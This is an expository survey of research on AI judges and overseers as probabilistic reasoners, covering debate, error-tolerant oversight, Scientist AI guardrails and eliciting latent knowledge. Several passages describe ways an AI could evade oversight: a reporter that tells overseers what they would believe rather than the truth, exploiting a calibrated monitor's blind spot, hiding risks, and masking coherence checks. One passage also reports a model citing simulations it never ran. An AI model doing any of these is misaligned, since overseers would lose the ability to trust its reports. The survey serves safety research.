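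Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so a better test compares a model's answers with an exact posterior. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, ran such a test in November, using a problem like the one with two alarms on a piece of code. A hidden fact is true or false. Two sources give three reports each, and each report is right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source may share an error, and the prompt states how strong this dependence is. The models judged 2,976 such cases.

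When the correlation between one source's reports is 0.3, three agreeing reports carry as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both using a low reasoning setting, also gave them a weight of 1.70. Two smaller models answered without reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted, giving the three reports a weight of 2.64, and GPT-6 Luna was conservative, giving them 0.67. Starting from a 50% prior, the correct posterior is 74%, but Haiku's weight implies 84% and Luna's implies 60%. Even when the reports were exact copies, Haiku counted three of them as nearly three independent ones.

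Telling a model to count each source once is a common remedy for double counting, but Shao and colleagues found that it helps some judges and harms others. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, which raised their mean squared distance from the correct posterior by 0.044. Luna followed it in only 165 cases, yet its error fell by 0.014. The instruction made Haiku less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate, by the same amount, when they were copies. An overseer should therefore measure how a judge weighs evidence before trying to correct the judge.

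The best current models are therefore nearly ideal judges for this problem. But the problem has only three hidden yes-or-no variables, so a full table of their possible combinations has eight rows.

### Reasoning, code and the step from belief to verdict

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses a larger problem, in which a model has to identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. The model chooses among six experiments, sees the results and updates a stated prior. In the simple version, a formula gives the likelihood of each result. By the end, five open-weight models that answered without reasoning gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

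In the hard version, no formula gives the likelihoods, because each one is an average over eight hidden attributes of the protein. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed estimating them by simulation but, without a way to run code, reported results from simulations it had never run. With a Python environment, it wrote a working sampler and came close to the reference posterior. AI judges should therefore have a way to run code, and any simulation they cite should be checked to confirm that it took place. Running code doesn't make inference tractable in general. Sampling worked here because there were eight hypotheses and at most six results, and the model could estimate each likelihood separately.

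Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. They asked about related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site and the same film scoring less. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke a law of probability in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked within one conversation, the rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B's answers broke a law once. This matters for protocols that split an argument into subclaims and send each to a fresh copy of the judge, because each copy's answer may be reasonable on its own but inconsistent with the others.

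A model can state an accurate probability and still make a bad decision. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a probability and, separately, for a decision. They divide the extra loss from a bad decision into the part that would follow from acting on the stated probability and a remainder. Suppose approving unsafe code carries a loss of 10 and rejecting safe code a loss of 1, which gives the same 9% threshold for rejection as in the first code example. The correct posterior is 5%, but a judge says 15% and approves anyway. Acting on the stated probability would have added 0.45 to the average loss, and ignoring it avoided that increase. The total extra loss is therefore zero, so a record of decisions alone would not reveal either error.

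With reasoning, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that caused a loss on cases with at most one relevant feature. As the number of features rose to five, they made errors, mostly in their beliefs. Some of these may be reasonable disagreements, because the prompt didn't specify how the features combine, and the measured losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers under a different assumption. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had trouble with the decision itself, choosing the action that matched the probability only 87–90% of the time even when the prompt included that probability.

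Training can also improve a model's beliefs without improving its decisions, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding models for accurate beliefs didn't necessarily improve the models' decisions, and that rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but not the stated beliefs. An overseer who trains a judge on verdicts therefore shouldn't assume that its probabilities have become trustworthy.

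### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

A Bayesian reaches the same final belief whatever order the evidence arrives in, but language models often don't. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told the models to update by Bayes' rule. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function. Reordering the observations never changed the Gaussian process's final state, but it could change the language model's final beliefs. Someone who controls the order of the evidence can therefore sway a model's judgment without hiding or inventing anything.

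Long conversations cause further problems, which differ between models. In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, changed its beliefs by the right amount at first but by too little later. *BayesBench* (2026) finds that larger open-weight models infer hidden facts better than smaller ones, but their estimates of a coin's bias can become too extreme.

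Over-reaction can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. For a Bayesian with belief $p$, the squared changes in $p$ add up, on average, to the fall in $p(1-p)$, which measures uncertainty. If a judge moves from 50% to 90% and then back to 60%, the squared changes add up to $0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25$, but uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. One such reversal could be chance, but a judge whose squared changes regularly exceed the fall in uncertainty is reacting to noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to reasoning models that search for good biochemical designs. The models over-reacted and showed no sign of sticking to early beliefs. An overseer could run the same test on the past cases of any judge who reports probabilities along the way.

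These models had to work out how the evidence arose, while the near-perfect scores come from problems where this was given. Most real oversight is more like the biochemical search.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to update better. The models recommend flights to a simulated user, who may prefer cheap flights, short ones, early ones or some combination. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. There are only 624 possible users, so a program can compute the exact posterior over the user's preferences.

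After five rounds, that program predicts the user's choice 81% of the time. Human participants, tested on 48 of the users, reached 47%. The best untrained model, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, but most of the others stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everybody wants the cheapest flight.

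Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. One method used the flights that users had chosen, and the other used the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on the users' choices | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

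The ideal Bayesian assistant's guesses teach a model better than correct answers do because they depend only on evidence available to the model. After one round, that evidence leaves several preferences open, and even the ideal assistant is right only 58% of the time, so a model trained on the user's choice has to predict something the evidence doesn't determine. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products on the web.

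*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Gemma 2 9B trained on Bayesian guesses and on users' choices. The Bayesian-trained model chose the same flight as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other model. Reordering the evidence did not significantly affect either model. Simple classifiers could recover approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one. When Tsvilodub and colleagues copied the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the other model, its choices improved, but not to the Bayesian-trained model's level. The training therefore changed both the model's beliefs and how it used them.

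But this method needs a program that can already compute the posterior. It can teach a skill using problems where exact inference takes little computation. Experiments on each new task are needed to find out whether the skill carries over to problems where nobody can check it.

### How often judges of debates are right

In most debate experiments, a judge uses the debaters' arguments and quotations to answer a question about a story that only the debaters can read. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates of this kind didn't help people. Later experiments with longer debates had better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports that human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a lone expert defended a wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*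 (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

These results depend on the hidden story because quotations from it are easy to verify, so the debater on the true side can often win by showing one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks, such as mathematics, where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Debate still beat consultancy, but whether it beat letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. These tasks match the case of a judge who lacks computing power rather than information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that the judge also has to be good enough to begin with.

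*Confirmation Bias*, presented by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues at a conference in January 2026, gives another reason for caution. They reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple protocols seemed to work and concluded that the human judges had probably known things the models did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve. In their own two experiments, judges knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and the protocols brought no overall gain. Arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong, but people who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was false. In those cases the extra effort strengthened a mistaken belief, so this error, like base-rate neglect, doesn't seem to come from a shortage of computation.

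AI systems are now also more persuasive than most people a judge is likely to have met. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This makes consultancy look worse, but it needn't make debate worse, because both sides have the skill, and Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The donations experiment didn't test whether judges can still tell truth from falsehood.

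Forecasting contests score predictions against what actually happens, so they don't need a human verdict. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), the human team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier it had led by 20 points. An AI judge's probabilities can be about as good as an expert's on questions that resolve within months. But forecasters get regular feedback on such questions, which overseers often lack.

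### What wrong verdicts do to a model in training

A wrong verdict spoils one decision if the overseer uses verdicts only to approve or reject, but it can affect many later answers if the verdicts also train the AI. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied how many later answers one mistake can affect.

In a model by Lechner and colleagues, each round begins with a yes-or-no question. The debaters propose an answer and exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer, and they know only a list of possible rules for how the judge reacts to arguments. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when every verdict follows the judge's true rule. The researchers prove that, for every $d$, there is a learning problem in which $k$ wrong verdicts force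 on the order of $d \cdot k$ mistakes.

The proof uses a problem in which the same question is asked repeatedly and there are $4d$ possible arguments. Either the answer is "no" and the judge always says "no", or the answer is "yes" and the judge says "yes" only on hearing one particular argument. The debaters don't know which argument that is, and they can try two per round, so they need $2d$ rounds to try them all. Until then, they can do no better than alternate between proposing "yes" and "no", which gives $d$ mistakes.

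If the judge wrongly says "no" the first $k$ times it hears the decisive argument, the debaters have to try every argument $k+1$ times before they can rule it out. That takes $2d(k+1)$ rounds, and the learner is wrong in half of them throughout. For $d = 50$, the learner makes 50 mistakes with a reliable judge and 550 with a judge that errs ten times, even though those ten errors are less than 1% of the 1,100 verdicts.

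A learner who sees the true answers directly, except for $k$ corrupted ones, is harmed much less. Its mistakes beyond $k$ grow only with the square root of $k$, so its long-run error rate falls to the rate of corruption. In debate, the error rate can stay above the rate of corruption even when the errors are random. In another of the paper's examples, the judge reaches the right answer for three of every four combinations of arguments. The debaters can choose arguments at random, go with the majority of past verdicts, and expect fewer than nine mistakes however long training lasts. If the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, right and wrong verdicts become equally common, since $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The verdicts then contain no information about the right answer, so the learner is wrong half the time however long it trains.

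These are worst cases, and many learning problems may be far easier. For any problem with finite $d$, debaters who cooperate to find the truth have a strategy that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. Lechner and colleagues also give a problem where cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters who each minimise their worst possible losses may be wrong half the time. The opposed debaters fail more because of this objective than because of their rivalry. Their worst case involves other questions, so the objective gives them no reason to learn the answer to this one, and they keep guessing even though a single verdict reveals it.

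Real errors are unlikely to be random. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If a judge rewards a flawed argument because it can't see the flaw, training makes such arguments more common, and the judge's error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

### Letting the critic assume some errors

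Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that allows for human errors whose locations are unknown. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction with answers of his choice. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such set of errors.

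Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, so Bob may change ten answers. In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 studies support Alice's claim about the majority, Bob would have to change 17 answers to defeat her. In the 100-step argument, he would have to change only one. The proposal therefore favours arguments with many independent supports, which prover-estimator debate also needs.

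The result depends heavily on which list of questions the fraction refers to. If the list covers a million questions that people might ordinarily face, 0.1% is a thousand answers, and Bob can overturn everything Alice says about the 99 studies. Wei Dai raised a version of this objection, arguing that Bob can change the answers to every question relevant to a dispute because those questions are a tiny share of all questions. If the list included only the questions that trained debaters actually put to people, Bob could change few answers, but the assumption about human error would be harder to believe because debaters may steer towards the questions people get wrong.

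Bob also has to commit to his set in a form others can check. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff decides whether to reject the human answer and is then reset, so that his choices can't depend on one another. Sampling questions from the list shows whether Cliff rejects too many answers. Cliff would have to anticipate much of the debate, and Irving leaves open how an AI with limited computing power could do this.

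Dai also asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true answers. Irving replied that, for some questions, teams of experts with more time could provide better answers to compare with. Alternatively, he suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the AI stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. That would show how much protection the overseer can have while the AI still makes useful progress, but not how often people are wrong.

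## Training an AI to supply the posterior

Bayesian teaching, in which a model learns to imitate an exact Bayesian program, works only where such a program exists. Another way to train a judge needs only a simulator. For the fault example, the simulator draws the faults $a$, $b$ and $c$ at random and works out which tests fail. A neural network sees the test results and states a probability for $b$. The simulator knows whether $b$ was present, so it can charge the network the squared difference between its answer and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. When both tests fail, $b$ is present in four fifths of the simulated cases, so a network that answers $q$ pays on average

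$$0.8\,(1-q)^2 + 0.2\,q^2 = 0.16 + (q - 0.8)^2.$$

The loss is smallest at $q = 0.8$, which is the posterior, even though nobody computed it. The same holds for every other pattern of test results.

This technique is amortised inference, in which the overseer does a large amount of computation once, during training, and reuses the result for all later queries. The bounded-variance algorithm used about 67,000 simulated cases to answer one question about two alarms. Counting only simulation, a network trained on ten million cases would take less computation than the algorithm after about 150 such questions. Liu's tally of simulated signals is a simple version that uses a lookup table. A neural network can also answer when the evidence never came up in training, provided it resembles evidence that did.

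### What training leaves uncorrected

If the simulator misrepresents the world, the network learns the wrong posterior. Even with a perfect simulator, the network may be too small, or trained too briefly, to learn the right one. Training also weights each error by how often the evidence occurs. If a pattern of evidence occurs once in a million cases, answering 0 when the truth is 1 adds only a millionth to the average loss. Almost any detailed file is rarer than that, so the network's answer depends on how well it generalises from other files.

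A trained network answers quickly, so the hardness theorems apply to it as they do to any other fast method. Unlimited training does not get around them, even if the overseer needs only one model of the world and can study it for years, because a single Bayesian network can contain every 3SAT formula of a given size. With 300 variables, for example, the network can include all of the roughly 36 million clauses that join three of them, each with a switch that turns it on or off. The evidence consists of the switch positions and the fact that every active clause is true. A trained network of polynomial size that kept its error below 1/2 for all such evidence would solve 3SAT at that size. Under the assumption NP ⊄ P/poly, which the theorem on high-treewidth graphs also uses, no amount of training can produce such networks as the number of variables grows.

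Amortised inference aims for a small average error on simulated cases, which is often but not always achievable. For example, if the evidence is securely encrypted, no feasible amount of training on simulated messages will find the private key.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) proposes to build an overseer, called Scientist AI, in this way. Its world model generates theories in the form of causal models and weights each one by its prior times the likelihood of the data. The prior falls exponentially with the theory's length in bits. A neural network, called the inference machine, learns to answer questions by averaging over these theories. The world model generates synthetic cases for part of the network's training.

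The world model is kept separate from the inference machine because describing how a world works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and perfect play is computationally infeasible. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. Similarly, the world model needs enough real data to identify good theories, and the inference machine can then train on as many synthetic cases as the developer can afford.

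The proposed training methods, which include a family called GFlowNets, need only the prior times the likelihood, so no one has to know the posterior over theories. In the fault example, each of the five settings that explain both failures has a weight of 1/8, so a correct generator must produce them equally often. The training objective has one best solution, the exact posterior, and the paper concludes that more computation brings the machine closer to it. By contrast, it says, current language models tend to become more deceptive with more training.

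Convergence in this sense is compatible with the hardness results because it doesn't specify how much computation is enough. There may also be no sign that the machine is far from the answer. Suppose the generator has found the four explanations in which $b$ is present but missed a fifth, in which $b$ is absent. It produces each of the four a quarter of the time. These are the right relative frequencies, but the inference machine assigns $b$ a probability of 1. The four explanations don't reveal the fifth, which in a formula with sixty variables could be any of about $10^{18}$ settings.

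The paper acknowledges this problem and compares the search to a person with poor sight trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. It suggests giving the machine all existing human theories, which at least keeps it from overlooking those. For smaller errors it proposes confidence intervals, and it calls the uncertainty that more computing could remove "computational uncertainty". But an interval estimated from known explanations can fail to account for an undiscovered one.

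The machine will also tend to underestimate the likelihood of the data under theories that are hard to compute with, because that likelihood is often itself an intractable sum. The paper presents this as mostly useful, since it explains why a scientist predicts a large molecule's behaviour with chemistry instead of quantum equations. For an overseer it is also a source of bias, because the true theory may be one that is hard to compute with.

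The training objective also has a unique optimum only when a question's premises are consistent. If the premises have probability zero, any answer satisfies the objective, and the paper raises the concern that a hidden agent could exploit this freedom. It proposes asking only consistent questions. But when the premise is a long logical formula, checking its consistency means solving SAT.

### Bounds on harm

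A guardrail blocks an AI's action if the estimated risk is too high, so it needs a bound on how far the true risk could exceed the estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which, the safe choice is to use the theory that predicts the most harm. The paper's bounds refine this by taking into account how plausible each theory is.

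| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 30% | 5% | 0.015 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.050 |

Averaging over the theories gives a 7.1% risk. The cautious rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted risk, here C, and uses that theory's prediction of 50%. If the true theory has the highest posterior, this can't be an underestimate, since a less probable theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm. When observations are independent draws from one source and the prior gives the true theory some weight, the true theory almost surely has the highest posterior from some point on, after which the rule never underestimates the risk.

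The result doesn't establish when that happens. Suppose the true theory predicts that a system passes 90% of tests and a competing theory predicts 50%. Over a typical run, the odds in favour of the true theory then grow by a factor of about 1.44 per test, so overcoming prior odds of a million to one against it takes about 38 tests. The proof also requires theories to differ in what they predict about the observations. If two theories make the same predictions about everything observed, and differ only about what an AI will do once nobody is watching, their relative odds stay the same however much data is collected.

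Bengio and colleagues also consider data that are not independent, where the true theory may never take the lead. A weaker fact still holds. If its prior is $\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior never falls below $\delta\pi$. The average risk includes the true theory's share, so

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{data})}{\delta\,\pi}.$$

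With a prior of one in a thousand and $\delta = 5\%$, the true risk could be 20,000 times the average. To guarantee that the true risk is below 1%, the guardrail must block every action whose average risk exceeds one in two million.

The bounds assume exact posteriors. A network accurate to within a percentage point is too imprecise for a threshold of one in two million. The guardrail would need a small relative error, and guaranteeing that is NP-hard even with no evidence to condition on.

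In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues ask a different question: could training produce a predictor that hides risks in order to bring about some harm? They rule out any training signal that depends on what happens after a prediction is released. They then group possible predictors by their training loss and prove that

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R.$$

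Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C$ is the most training can multiply that share by. If $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion.

The safety argument depends on these two numbers, and the case that they are small is informal. The paper considers harms that require the guardrail to underestimate the risk on many separate queries. If a harm required errors on forty queries, and each error occurred independently half the time, all forty would occur together about once in a trillion attempts. But the errors may not be independent, because a single missed theory could lower all forty risk estimates. The paper also measures danger by the exact posterior, so it does not cover hazards that the data fail to reveal, and its accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and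 computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal safety case, which overstates the result because nobody has measured the theorem's main inputs.

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The research LawZero lists consists of proposals, theory and experiments on existing language models, with no results yet from a trained Scientist AI.

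### Reporting what the AI knows or what a person would believe

Most powerful AI systems are not built to report posteriors, but they may contain the relevant knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people approve sequences whose forecasts look good. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake would also look good on camera. The predictor may forecast that video correctly by calculating that the diamond will be gone. The developer therefore adds a reporter, a second output that answers the overseer's questions using the predictor's internal calculations.

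For their test case, the predictor does inference in one Bayesian network and the human in another. People label the training questions, and two very different reporters fit those labels:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into the human's terms. It says the diamond is gone.
- The human simulator takes the forecast video and works out what a person who saw it would conclude. It says the diamond is safe.

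On questions that people answer correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better.

Giving the human more computing power would not solve this. Christiano and colleagues consider having people operate the vault themselves and label their own tricks that other people would miss. A reporter that does the best possible inference in the human's network could still match those labels. It would fail later, when the AI tampers with the camera using some property of transistors that the human's network leaves out. Even an ideal Bayesian judge with that network would think the diamond was safe. This failure comes from a gap in the human's model of the world, whereas the hardness theorems apply even to judges whose model is correct.

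Still, Christiano and his co-authors proposed penalising reporters for computation time in order to favour the honest one. The predictor has already done its own inference, so a direct translator might only have to look up the result, while a human simulator has to do fresh inference in the human's network for every question.

Their counterexample is a very large predictor. If its network has $10^{13}$ nodes, checking whether a diamond is in the room may require consulting a great many of them, while the computation needed to simulate a human stays the same. They worked this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. People in that world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects. To report an object, the translator must check every cell in its pattern, so its computation grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator works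 from the coarse counts, and its computation grows more slowly. With large enough objects, simulating a human takes less computation than translating honestly.

Exact inference in the human's network is intractable, but the simulator only has to match the labels, and the translator could not solve a problem such as reading an encrypted message either. The penalty would work if the training data included inference problems that the predictor had solved and the simulator could not solve with little compute. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out constructing such data, and considered this approach more promising than their earlier ideas.

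A refinement penalizes the reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it uses. An honest reporter can stop once the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, but a simulator has to wait for the final video. This approach fails if the robber first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will notice, and then decides whether to steal. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. It can do this right after the tampering, before an honest reporter could know the answer.

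ARC then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal. Some rewarded reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes but the video does not. A human simulator can pass this test by using that state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Other proposals compressed the predictor's state as far as possible while keeping enough information to answer a set of questions. The best compression might be an encoding of what a human would believe, but the obvious way to compute that encoding involves listing every possible world. ARC was unsure whether any method needs less computation. If none does, the difficulty of inference would put the dishonest reporter at a disadvantage.

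Scientist AI is designed to avoid the problem through its training data. If a document states $X$, the data record that someone wrote $X$, and the machine treats "$X$ is true" as one possible hidden cause. An overseer can then ask whether $X$ is true rather than what people would write about it. This helps only if the variable labelled "$X$ is true" tracks the truth and not what people would conclude. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, because one fact can compactly explain many reports. They say that this assumption needs testing and that their design only partly solves the problem, since some of the machine's knowledge may not be expressible in words. The assumption may not hold for ARC's large predictors, because describing what people believe can be simpler for them than translating the facts into human terms.

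### Testing a learned posterior

An overseer who can't calculate the posterior can still test a machine that supplies it, for example by checking its calibration on questions that later resolve, but a machine can pass this test and still be exploited. Suppose ten files in a thousand share a feature that makes them certain to be unsafe, and 9.1% of the other 990 are unsafe. A machine that overlooks the feature and assigns every file a 10% chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated. An AI that discovers this can submit only files with the feature, and all of them will be unsafe even though the machine still assigns each one 10%.

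Checking small probabilities also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an event's rate is below one in a thousand, the overseer needs about 3,000 cases without the event. For the guardrail's threshold of one in two million, the overseer needs about six million.

Resolved questions can expose a human simulator if the answers surprised people, because the simulator will have predicted their mistaken belief. But a reporter that predicts what people will eventually conclude also passes this test, because it gives wrong answers only to questions whose true answers people never learn.

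An overseer can check an AI's coherence without knowing any true answers, by asking related questions and checking that the probabilities fit together. Christiano and colleagues give an example where this could reveal a human simulator. Suppose an odd pattern of memory access gives a 49% chance that the camera is tampered with, and there is separately a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The predictor knows this, but people think tampering is just as unlikely as a successful defence. The diamond will look safe about half the time, and a person who sees it will consider the two explanations equally likely.

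| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| Thief stopped | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The two events are independent for the direct translator but almost mutually exclusive for the simulator, which gives "both" a probability well below the roughly 6% that independence would imply. An overseer who found many such patterns could suspect that the reporter was inferring events from the video.

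A reporter under pressure to look consistent could learn to remove the pattern. It would need to know where the human's model is wrong, but a model twice the size of the human's might be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times larger, this would take far less computation than translating honestly. Coherence also doesn't show that a posterior is accurate, since the exact posterior of a wrong model is perfectly coherent, and so is a prior that ignores the evidence.

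Comparing the machine with exact answers avoids these problems where exact answers are available. The test cases can have many variables. Variable elimination can handle a network of a thousand yes-or-no variables with treewidth 20 in about two billion steps, which takes a few seconds, and a powerful prover can use sum-check to certify the answers to some harder cases. But the overseer mostly tests the machine on networks where inference is tractable, and good performance there is weak evidence of good performance where it is intractable. It also doesn't show that the network describes the world correctly.

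The overseer can use Dagum and Luby's variable-by-variable search to test the machine on larger cases where nobody knows the posterior. The overseer picks a random setting of 300 variables, builds a formula that this setting satisfies, and runs the search using the machine's answers. If the search finds no satisfying setting, at least one answer was wrong by 1/2 or more. Smaller errors can go unnoticed. Randomly built formulas may be easier than those an adversary would choose. To find harder ones, the overseer could give a second AI a copy of the machine and reward it for finding formulas that the machine gets wrong. Even if the second AI finds none, a stronger one might.
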